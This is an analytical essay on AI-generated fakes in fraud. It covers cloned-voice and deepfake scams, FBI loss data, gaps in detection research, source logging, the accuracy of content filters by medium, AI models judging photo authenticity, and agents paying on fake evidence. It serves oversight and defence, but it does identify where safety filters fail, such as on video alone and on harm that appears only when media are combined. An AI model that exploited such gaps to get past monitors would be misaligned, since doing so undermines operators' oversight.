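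For content generated from scratch, detectors work best on text, but few people would want to block a message just because a chatbot wrote it, because many honest people use AI to write or polish their messages. Someone who claims to be a particular executive but speaks in a synthetic voice is much more suspicious, because the real executive would normally use their own voice.

### Receipts, damage photographs and identity checks

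Image fraud often consists of many small claims. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents found in September by AppZen, an expense-software company, up from none a year earlier. This is a share of the fakes that AppZen caught, so it does not show how common fake receipts are or how many got through. But expense systems are one place where companies already check images automatically, and detection there prevents some losses.

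Insurers have a similar problem, though their figures often include ordinary photo editing. Allianz UK said in 2024 that claims with manipulated images, videos or documents had risen 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. In one case, someone took a photograph of a van from social media, added damage to the bumper and submitted a fake repair bill. An image detector could miss such a small edit, but the insurer could instead look for the original photograph or inspect the van.

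Identity checks are the clearest example of software failing in the channel where the fraud took place. When Hong Kong police described the Arup case, they also reported arrests over eight stolen identity cards. The suspects had used the cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and deepfakes had fooled facial recognition at least 20 times. Facial recognition, like voice verification, may not test whether its input is synthetic. Better detection could have mattered in the identity card case because the bank or lender relied on an automatic decision.

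### Music: real songs, false listeners

Streaming fraud works differently, because nobody has to believe that a person made the music. The fraudster uploads tracks and has automated accounts play them to collect royalties. Generative AI supplies so many tracks that no single one needs a suspicious number of plays.

The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If both figures held at the same time, fraudulent plays of AI tracks would make up at most about 2.6% of all streams on Deezer.

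Deezer detects and labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so detection software matters far more in streaming fraud than in the phone frauds. But the evidence of fraud comes from accounts' listening patterns. A detector for AI music can't identify the fraud by itself, because someone may upload an AI track honestly, and automated accounts can also play music that people recorded.

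The best-known prosecution depends on that kind of evidence. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by streaming hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. The indictment quotes his own estimate of the income from 1,040 accounts that each played 636 songs a day at half a cent per play:

1,040 × 636 × $0.005 ≈ $3,307 a day

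or about $1.2 million a year. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes royalties in the United States, questioned Smith and withheld payments in 2023. His alleged victims were the musicians who would otherwise have shared the royalties, and none of them had to hear or misjudge a song.

### What the FBI's totals can and cannot show

In 2025, the FBI received just over a million complaints with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them "AI related", with losses of $893 million.

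| Crime type | All losses | AI-related losses | AI share of losses | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | 4,356 |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | 135 |
| Tech support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | 574 |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | 626 |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% | 691 |
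| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% | 1,764 |
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | 22,364 |

"Business email compromise" covers schemes to redirect company payments and can include phone and video calls.

The FBI applies this broad label when the information in a complaint refers to AI. A victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic would probably not mention AI, so the total can be too low. It can also be too high, because an investment scam that promises profits from an "AI trading robot" could get the label without using any synthetic content. The definition therefore does not support treating the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* does.

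The FBI suggests that many investment victims don't realise how much AI their scammers used, since total investment losses exceed $8 billion. That may be true, but the losses that victims didn't link to AI could equally come from scams that didn't use it.

The categories also mix media. The investment total can include chatbot conversations, celebrity videos and cloned voices, and the business category combines AI-written emails with cloned calls. Only the figure for scams in which a supposed relative calls in distress, often with a cloned voice, comes close to measuring a single medium. AI-related complainants lost just over $5 million to these scams. The AI table gives crime types for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so the type of about 40% is unclear.

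The November indictment suggests that the FBI's figure for AI-related business losses is a poor guide to the real total. The five US victims that ABC News lists allegedly lost $20.4 million between them. That equals two-thirds of the AI-related business losses the FBI recorded nationwide in 2025, although the scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. Either a few schemes cause most of the losses or, more likely, many companies' complaints don't mention AI or never reach the FBI.

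Financial totals are also a poor measure of harm that involves no payment. Extortion was the second most common AI-related crime, but its losses averaged less than $1,700 per complaint. Losing money may be the smaller part of the harm to someone blackmailed with a fake sexual image.

### Did researchers prepare for the wrong fakes?

Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers built detectors for fake videos of politicians while most of the harm arrived elsewhere. The paper sorts 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they address. The other 49 were surveys, watermarking papers and general methods, which leaves 389:

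| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public-figure face swaps and talking heads | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned or other synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual images made by peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Content spread through messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Among actual harms, Raza gives most weight to sexual images people make of classmates and acquaintances and to voice-clone fraud. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In contrast, Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election in 2024.

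The broad finding about research looks sound, but "public-figure video" is a misleading label for the largest category. The category includes any paper that mainly tests its detector on FaceForensics++ or similar collections, regardless of which fraud the detector might help prevent. Some of those collections use paid actors, and a few contain images instead of video. Many of these papers are about manipulated faces in general, and their detectors could in principle help on a video call like the one at Arup.

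Raza sorted the papers using weighted keywords from their titles and abstracts, assigned ties to the rarer categories to reduce bias, and did not check a sample by hand. Raza also estimated that the largest category's share would fall to about half if every doubtful classification had wrongly added a paper to it. That estimate may be too low, because the low-confidence papers make up 7.8% of the 438, or about 34, and removing all of them from the largest category would leave it with 62% of the 389.

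The choice of papers is a more serious limitation. The search terms covered deepfakes, face swaps and synthetic speech but not AI-written text, so the comparison doesn't cover research on text detection. It also undersamples security conferences and leaves out 2026, by which time some researchers were testing detectors on speech sent through calling apps.

The evidence on harm is weaker. Raza cites the FBI for the claims that synthetic-media complaints are growing rapidly, that losses are in the billions, and that voice-clone calls are the fastest-growing harm by reported loss. But the FBI's 2025 tables mark the AI label as "not captured" for 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show a trend. Reported losses from all AI-related complaints in 2025 were under $1 billion, and the distress calls accounted for about 0.6% of that. Voice-clone fraud may well be growing quickly, as the company cases suggest,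 but the FBI statistics do not establish it.

Research on recognising famous faces may be less misplaced than Raza suggests. The FBI's largest AI category includes investment scams that use fake videos of celebrities and executives, and central banks keep reporting the same kind of fake. Scammers used these deepfakes to sell investments rather than to swing elections.

Raza answers several objections, including that a detector able to handle the hardest fakes would also handle the rest. None of the 438 papers trained a detector on face manipulation and then tested it on sexual images, live calls or messaging apps, so there is no evidence for this claim. Detectors also perform poorly on fakes from generators they weren't trained on, which makes the claim doubtful even within one medium.

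Another objection is that preparation prevented the election disaster. Raza replies that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed the known fakes, and that investigators traced a robocall with President Biden's cloned voice through reporting and subpoenas. This makes it unlikely that detectors deterred fakers, but we can't tell from it what would have happened if nobody had prepared.

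The most important objection is that voice scams exploit people's trust and sexual images spread because peers share them, so neither harm is mainly a detection problem. Raza replies that generative AI greatly increased the scale of both. That explains why the harm grew, but a better detector would not necessarily reduce it. A sexual image can hurt its target even when everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Raza partly accepts this and asks for tools that help victims find and remove images, which seem more useful than another real-or-fake score.

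### Do losses follow weak detectability?

The largest company losses do not correspond to how well detectors work on each medium. Fully generated video is the hardest medium for software to detect, but the reports on Fideuram mention only messages, documents and a phone call. Commercial speech detectors do well on clean recordings, yet a cloned voice helped scammers take €95 million. These cases are not a random sample, since companies may hide their losses and news outlets prefer dramatic ones, but they show that fraudsters can cause enormous losses with a medium even when good detectors exist for it.

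A detector can only prevent a fraud if someone uses it before the money is sent. In the frauds against executives, the victims used ordinary phones, WhatsApp and video calls, and did not mention detection software when they described what happened. Even if they had installed a detector, it would have had to work on audio compressed by the phone line and pick out the very few calls that were fraudulent.

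Nearly every case involves pressure and authority. The energy firm had an hour to pay, Fideuram had a deal to save, and the employees in the US indictment had to keep the transaction confidential. Secrecy especially helps a scammer because it stops the victim from asking a colleague. Arup's employee found the secrecy suspicious, but then trusted the video call over his doubts.

The payment method also affects how much victims lose. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for about 74% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI, and cryptocurrency payments are often hard to reverse. The fake in the Singapore case convinced the victim to pay, but the company recovered all its money because the victim reported the fraud quickly and police in Singapore and Hong Kong worked together.

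Detectors can still be useful for calls, depending on how cheaply someone can check an alarm by other means. Suppose one payment call in 10,000 is synthetic, and a detector catches 90% of fakes with a false positive rate of 1%. It would raise about 112 alarms for every fraud it caught. If each alarm led only to a call-back that cost $50 of staff time, catching one fraud would cost about $5,600, far less than any loss in the indictment. The same detector would be intolerable if every alarm blocked a customer's account.

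### Call-backs and personal questions

The attempt to defraud Ferrari failed because an executive asked a question the caller could not answer. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the executive received messages and then a call that seemed to come from the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and that the caller's accent was convincing. When the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up. A question like this works equally well against a cloned voice, a face swap and a human impressionist.

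Asking a personal question works only if the answer is private. The name of a child or a former employer may be online, and a scammer who has read someone's emails may know about the book too. Calling back on a number already on file is usually safer, because the scammer would also have to control the real person's phone.

Arup's employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office, but only after making the transfers. At the energy firm and in Singapore, the victims became suspicious only when the scammers asked for more money. A company could avoid relying on suspicion by requiring a call-back for every unusual payment above a set amount, including any the chairman orders. Fideuram's finance department would then have had to contact Intesa's chief executive directly, however sure the chairman was.

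A second opinion is worthless if the scammer chooses who gives it. In the Fideuram case and the US indictment, supposed lawyers gave the victims the kind of confirmation that a careful person might want. A victim who believes the executive and the lawyer are independent of each other will feel much safer after the second call, although both calls come from the same group. The employee needs to find the law firm's number without relying on the callers and ask the firm whether the lawyer is working on the deal.

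Checks of this kind have to work differently for mass scams, because viewers can't phone the governor of the Bank of Italy to confirm a video is real. The Central Bank of Malta tells people to ignore requests in such videos and to check its website for official communications. An insurer can ask to see the damaged car, and an employer can match a receipt to a card payment. These checks still work when a new generator makes fake voices, faces or receipts harder to recognise.

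## What do the differences imply for overseeing AI systems that produce several media?

A company that runs an AI system can record every output, so it doesn't need a detector to recognise them later. It has no record of how other people made the photographs, documents and calls they give the system. The differences in detectability between media therefore matter more for checking the system's inputs than for overseeing its outputs. Deciding whether an output is harmful is a separate problem, for which automated filters work about as well on images and speech as on text, but much worse on video on its own.

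### Origin, content and evidence

Suppose an insurer's AI assistant reads claims, examines customers' photographs, talks to customers on the phone, and explains each decision in a letter or short video. Some models already cover much of this range. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and video with sound as output.

The people overseeing the assistant have to establish the origin of an output (did the assistant make this video?), judge its content (is the decision correct, and is anything in the video harmful?) and check the evidence behind it (is the photograph of the car genuine?). Detection results can help with checking evidence, and with establishing origin when no record exists. They don't help with judging content, because an AI-written letter can be accurate and a genuine photograph can show someone else's car.

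The medium also affects whether synthetic evidence is a problem. A truthful account of an accident is still sound evidence for an insurance claim if a chatbot tidied it up, but a generated photograph of the damage proves nothing, even if the car really is dented. Weak image detection is therefore a bigger problem for the insurer than weak text detection.

### How much does weak detection matter?

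One position is that weak detection undermines oversight in general. If regulators, courts and journalists can't recognise synthetic content, they can't reliably trace a harmful item to the system that made it or count how many such items are circulating. Zhang and colleagues come close to this view, arguing that new capabilities have repeatedly reached the public before the defences against them, and that watermark checks and provenance records need cooperation between institutions, which current rules don't provide for.

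The opposing view is that whoever runs a system can log and mark its outputs at the source, and so doesn't need to detect them. A third position is that people should verify who sent an item and follow a fixed procedure, however convincing the item seems. Tan and colleagues partly support this position. They argue that courts should treat all visual evidence as open to challenge, and recommend combining trained human reviewers, AI screening and provenance records.

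These positions suit different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Operators can use logs to settle where an output came from, and procedure can settle many questions about evidence. The claim that weak detection undermines oversight is most convincing when the overseers are outsiders who can't see the logs. This is an inference, because the benchmarks measure detectors' accuracy, not whether greater accuracy improves oversight.

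### Logging at the source

For each output, the operator can store the time, the account, the request and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When someone later presents a file, the operator computes its hash and looks for a match. This works equally well for text, audio, images and video. The hashes also take up little space. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. At 32 bytes each, a week's hashes would take up 128 gigabytes, which would fit on many phones.

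A hash identifies only an exact copy. The operator needs a watermark or fingerprint to recognise a picture that has been compressed or cropped. For text, the operator can search its stored outputs for a few sentences that were left unchanged, and this may still work after editing has destroyed a watermark. But it requires storing users' conversations, which raises privacy problems.

OpenAI has gradually let outsiders check whether media came from its models. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes internal tools for recognising the company's own AI-generated video and audio. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), supported audio from its newer voice models has carried a SynthID watermark since 31 July 2026, and a public tool can check audio files for the watermark.

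A log covers only one operator's systems. A file with no match may come from another company's model or from a downloadable one, which leaves no record with any provider. An outside inspector also has to trust that the operator's log is complete, which is hard to justify if the inspector is investigating that operator.

### How long people need for each medium

The table compares how long a model takes to make an item with how long a person needs to review it. The generation times are the ones given earlier for current services. The review times assume that people read 250 words a minute, listen at normal speed and watch a clip twice. The review time for images is the median from Tan and colleagues' experiment, in which people judged authenticity. Checking for harmful content might be quicker.

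| | Time to make | Time to review | Reviewers needed per generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-word page | 7 seconds | 2 minutes | 17 |
| Minute of speech | 5–6 seconds | 1 minute | 11 |
| Image | 1–60 seconds | 42 seconds | 1–42 |
| Ten-second video | 110 seconds | 20 seconds | fewer than 1 |

Video is the only medium in which one person could easily keep up with one generator, because video takes so long to generate. This advantage disappears when a service handles thousands of requests at once.

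Reviewers can save time by reading a transcript or looking at selected frames. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words, which take 36 minutes to read. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone, and a few frames may miss a brief event.

Popular services produce too much for people to check everything. Reviewing OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images at 42 seconds each would take about 1.2 million people working 40 hours a week. Checking one in a thousand would still take about 1,200 people. Operators therefore have to use automated filters for most outputs and have people review only samples and difficult cases.

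### Content filters compared by medium

A content filter checks whether material breaks a policy, regardless of who or what made it. One method Google Cloud suggests is to send each prompt or response to a second, cheaper model with instructions about what counts as unsafe. This works for all four media, but adds cost and delay.

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models, 13 of which could process video, as filters. It tested material that users send to AI systems, so the results may not apply exactly to generated outputs. The table shows the average for all filters and the median, which is less affected by a few extreme results.

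| | Text | Audio | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items caught, average | 86% | 90% | 89% | 42% |
| Unsafe items caught, median | 88% | 95% | 94% | 31% |
| Harmless items flagged, median | 4% | 3% | 2% | 4% |

The average for video overstates how well the filters detect unsafe content. Two filters caught 98% and 100% of the unsafe videos, but they also flagged about half of a set of completely blank videos, so they were probably not responding to the content. The best of the other 11 filters caught 65%.

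Words seem to make detection much easier. Average detection rose to 76% for videos with text and to 93% for videos with both text and audio. The filters may detect most harm from what people write or say, and miss harm that appears only in the picture.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many filters miss dangers that depend on the order of events because they treat a video as a set of still pictures. Filters that work from speech transcripts similarly miss a hostile tone or a revealing background sound.

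Zhu and colleagues trained a filter to reason about all four media before giving a verdict. The larger version averaged an F1 score of 82% on text, 92% on images, 81% on video and 86% on audio, so it did about as well on video as on text. But the same filter caught only 8% of the unsafe videos in a video-only test by Wang and colleagues. Part of this difference is probably because the filter was trained on material from three of the five video collections that Zhu and colleagues tested it on. Results also varied widely within a medium. On audio, for example, F1 scores ranged from 45% to 100% across collections.

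Filters do even worse when harm comes only from combining media. A photograph of two cleaning products is harmless, and so is the sentence "Help me mix these", but together they may form a dangerous request. In a test with pairs of this general kind, the filters caught 39% on average. An operator that runs separate filters on text and images would have little chance of catching such cases.

Accuracy also varies by subject. Four of the best filters averaged about 90% on illegal activity and fraud, but only 55% on a category of other sensitive topics that includes ethics and politics.

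### Do text safeguards work as well in other media?

Text safeguards don't always weaken in other media. OpenAI's own tests suggest that filters can work well on images and video when a company designs them for its own system. When OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters on video frames, captions and audio transcripts, they blocked 95.1% to 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category, and wrongly blocked 0.9% to 5.4% of acceptable ones.

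These results are compatible with the 42% average for video in Wang and colleagues' test, because Sora 2's filters also had text to analyze. An operator checking its own outputs usually has this advantage, since it knows what the user asked for. Someone who finds the same video online may have only the picture and sound.

As with detectors, most blocks would be wrong if unsafe videos were rare. If one video in a thousand were unsafe, only about 3% of blocked videos would be unsafe at the filters' error rates for violence. The real share may be higher, because OpenAI built its tests from adversarial prompts, and the acceptable videos in them were probably closer to the limits of what is allowed than ordinary videos are.

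OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests of two models with prompts written to produce forbidden images. An unsafe image reached the user for about 1.1% of these prompts with one model and 1.4% with the other. The models produced a safe image in more than three-quarters of cases, and the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest.

The same card compares media more directly, reporting that OpenAI's monitor for biological risks had similar detection rates and precision on images to its live text monitors. The card doesn't give the rates, but the result is some evidence that a text safeguard can work in another medium if developers adapt and test it there.

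The evidence for live speech is less direct. OpenAI says in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) that it designed the safeguards for its voice models to match those for text. The voice safeguards check the conversation as it happens and can interrupt a reply or end the call. But the published tests compare the new voice models with older ones, so they don't show whether the voice safeguards match those for text.

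None of these filters can establish that a video is truthful. A generated clip of a flooded street is harmless in a film but false in a news report. OpenAI acknowledges that some deceptive content depends so heavily on context that classifiers can't easily catch it.

### AI models as judges of authenticity

The insurer could ask an AI model whether a customer's photograph is genuine, but it should be careful with the answer. In Tan and colleagues' study, the four 2025 models accepted every real photograph but all missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed the same fake only about 10% of the time, so adding more models helps much less than it seems to.

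The models' stated confidence was misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7. This is partly because six of every seven images in the test were synthetic, so a model that confidently called most images real was bound to do badly. If few of the images were fake, most of those confident verdicts would be right, but they would still give little protection against the fakes.

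Asking models for reasons doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 called an image real, 96% of its explanations used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of AI artefacts. All four models judged a fake image of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes to be real with high confidence, while a human participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food that way.

The models may still be useful if the operator considers their confidence ratings as well as their verdicts. Tan and colleagues combined the two into a single score. By that score, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a synthetic image above a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. An operator could send images with middling scores for further checks, even if the model called them real.

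An operator could also compare the models' verdicts with people's. People were right and most of the models were wrong on 18.8% of the images, and the reverse was true for 10.4%. If the insurer investigated every disagreement, it would have to check about 29% of images like these. Both groups misjudged another 15.2%, which must have been fakes because the models accepted every real photograph.

Some newer models do not share this bias towards "real". In the portrait study discussed earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 caught nearly all the fakes but also rejected most of the real photographs. An operator therefore has to measure how often each new model accepts fakes and how often it rejects real material, using the kind of evidence it will have to check in practice.

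### Agents that act on synthetic evidence

A wrong verdict does more damage when the model can act on it. Zhang and colleagues note that AI agents can carry out financial operations before a human reviewer intervenes. For example, an agent may now pay a refund on a fake receipt without an employee checking it first.

People already submit AI-generated or AI-altered evidence. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers who allegedly used AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to claim refunds. The platforms said they couldn't tell whether AI had altered the images. Tan and colleagues also describe a California court that rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised its submission. People made the decisions in these cases, so the cases don't show how often such evidence misleads AI agents.

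The risk of using an agent depends on which errors it tends to make. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund claims, of which 100 include a fake photograph from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose images were hardest to detect in the study. If it caught fakes at the four models' average rate of 5.9%, it would pay about 94 of the 100 false claims. An agent that judged like the human participants would pay only about 52 of them, but it would also reject around 3,500 of the 9,900 genuine claims. Neither result is acceptable, so the agent shouldn't decide from the photograph alone.

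The best additional check depends on the medium. For a document, the agent can ask the bank or garage that supposedly issued it, using contact details it already has. For a photograph of a damaged product, it can compare the claim with delivery records or ask the customer to return the product. If a caller requests a payment, the agent needs to call back. If an email tells the agent to do something, the agent needs to check whether the sender has the authority to give that instruction, which a text detector can't determine.

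Verifying identity has limits too. A customer with a verified account can submit a fake photograph, and a real employee can pass on a fraudster's request in good faith. The operator can limit the damage by letting the agent make small or reversible payments on its own and requiring a separate check for any other payment.

### Combining evidence from several media

Lisena and colleagues argue that detectors should combine audio, video and text. A forger who copies someone's voice convincingly may still get the person's facial movements or habits of speech wrong. If noise spoils one source of evidence, another may still be usable.

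How much a combination adds depends on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the probability of that alarm if the item is fake, divided by its probability if the item is genuine. Suppose the insurer receives claims that each contain a voice message and a photograph. The audio detector raises an alarm on 50% of fake claims and 10% of genuine ones, a ratio of 5. The image detector does so on 40% and 10%, a ratio of 4. If the two kinds of alarm are independent among fake claims and also among genuine ones, then

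new odds = old odds × 5 × 4

Before any check, the odds that a claim is fake are 1 to 100. Two alarms raise the odds to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%, so most claims with two alarms are still genuine.

The alarms may not be independent. A customer with an old phone and a poor connection might send a heavily compressed photograph and a distorted voice message, so the same cause could produce two false alarms. In the table, each detector's error rates stay fixed, and only the overlap between alarms changes.

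| How the alarms coincide | Fake claims with both | Genuine claims with both | Combined ratio | Probability of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 1% | 20 | 17% |
| False alarms together twice as often | 20% | 2% | 10 | 9% |
| False alarms together five times as often | 20% | 5% | 4 | 4% |
| Correct alarms together as often as possible | 40% | 1% | 40 | 29% |

In the third row, two alarms are weaker evidence than an audio alarm would be if the insurer ran only the audio detector, which would give a probability of nearly 5%. In the last row, the overlap makes the evidence stronger because it occurs only among fakes. To find out which row applies, the insurer has to test both detectors on the same claims, including genuine ones with poor recordings, because the detectors' separate error rates aren't enough to work it out.

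The errors of the four models in Tan and colleagues' study overlapped. If half of a set of photographs were fake and all four models called one photograph real, the chance that it was fake would be 28%. Someone who wrongly assumed that the models' errors were independent would put that chance at 9%.

Agreement between media can mislead, since one model can generate a matching face and voice. A forger may also have supplied every document in a claim, so five consistent documents may be no better evidence than one.

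A check outside the submitted files can be far more informative. Suppose a garage, when asked, denies issuing 99% of forged repair bills and mistakenly denies issuing one in a thousand genuine ones. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 990. If the odds of forgery again start at 1 to 100, a denial would raise them to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, without using either detector.
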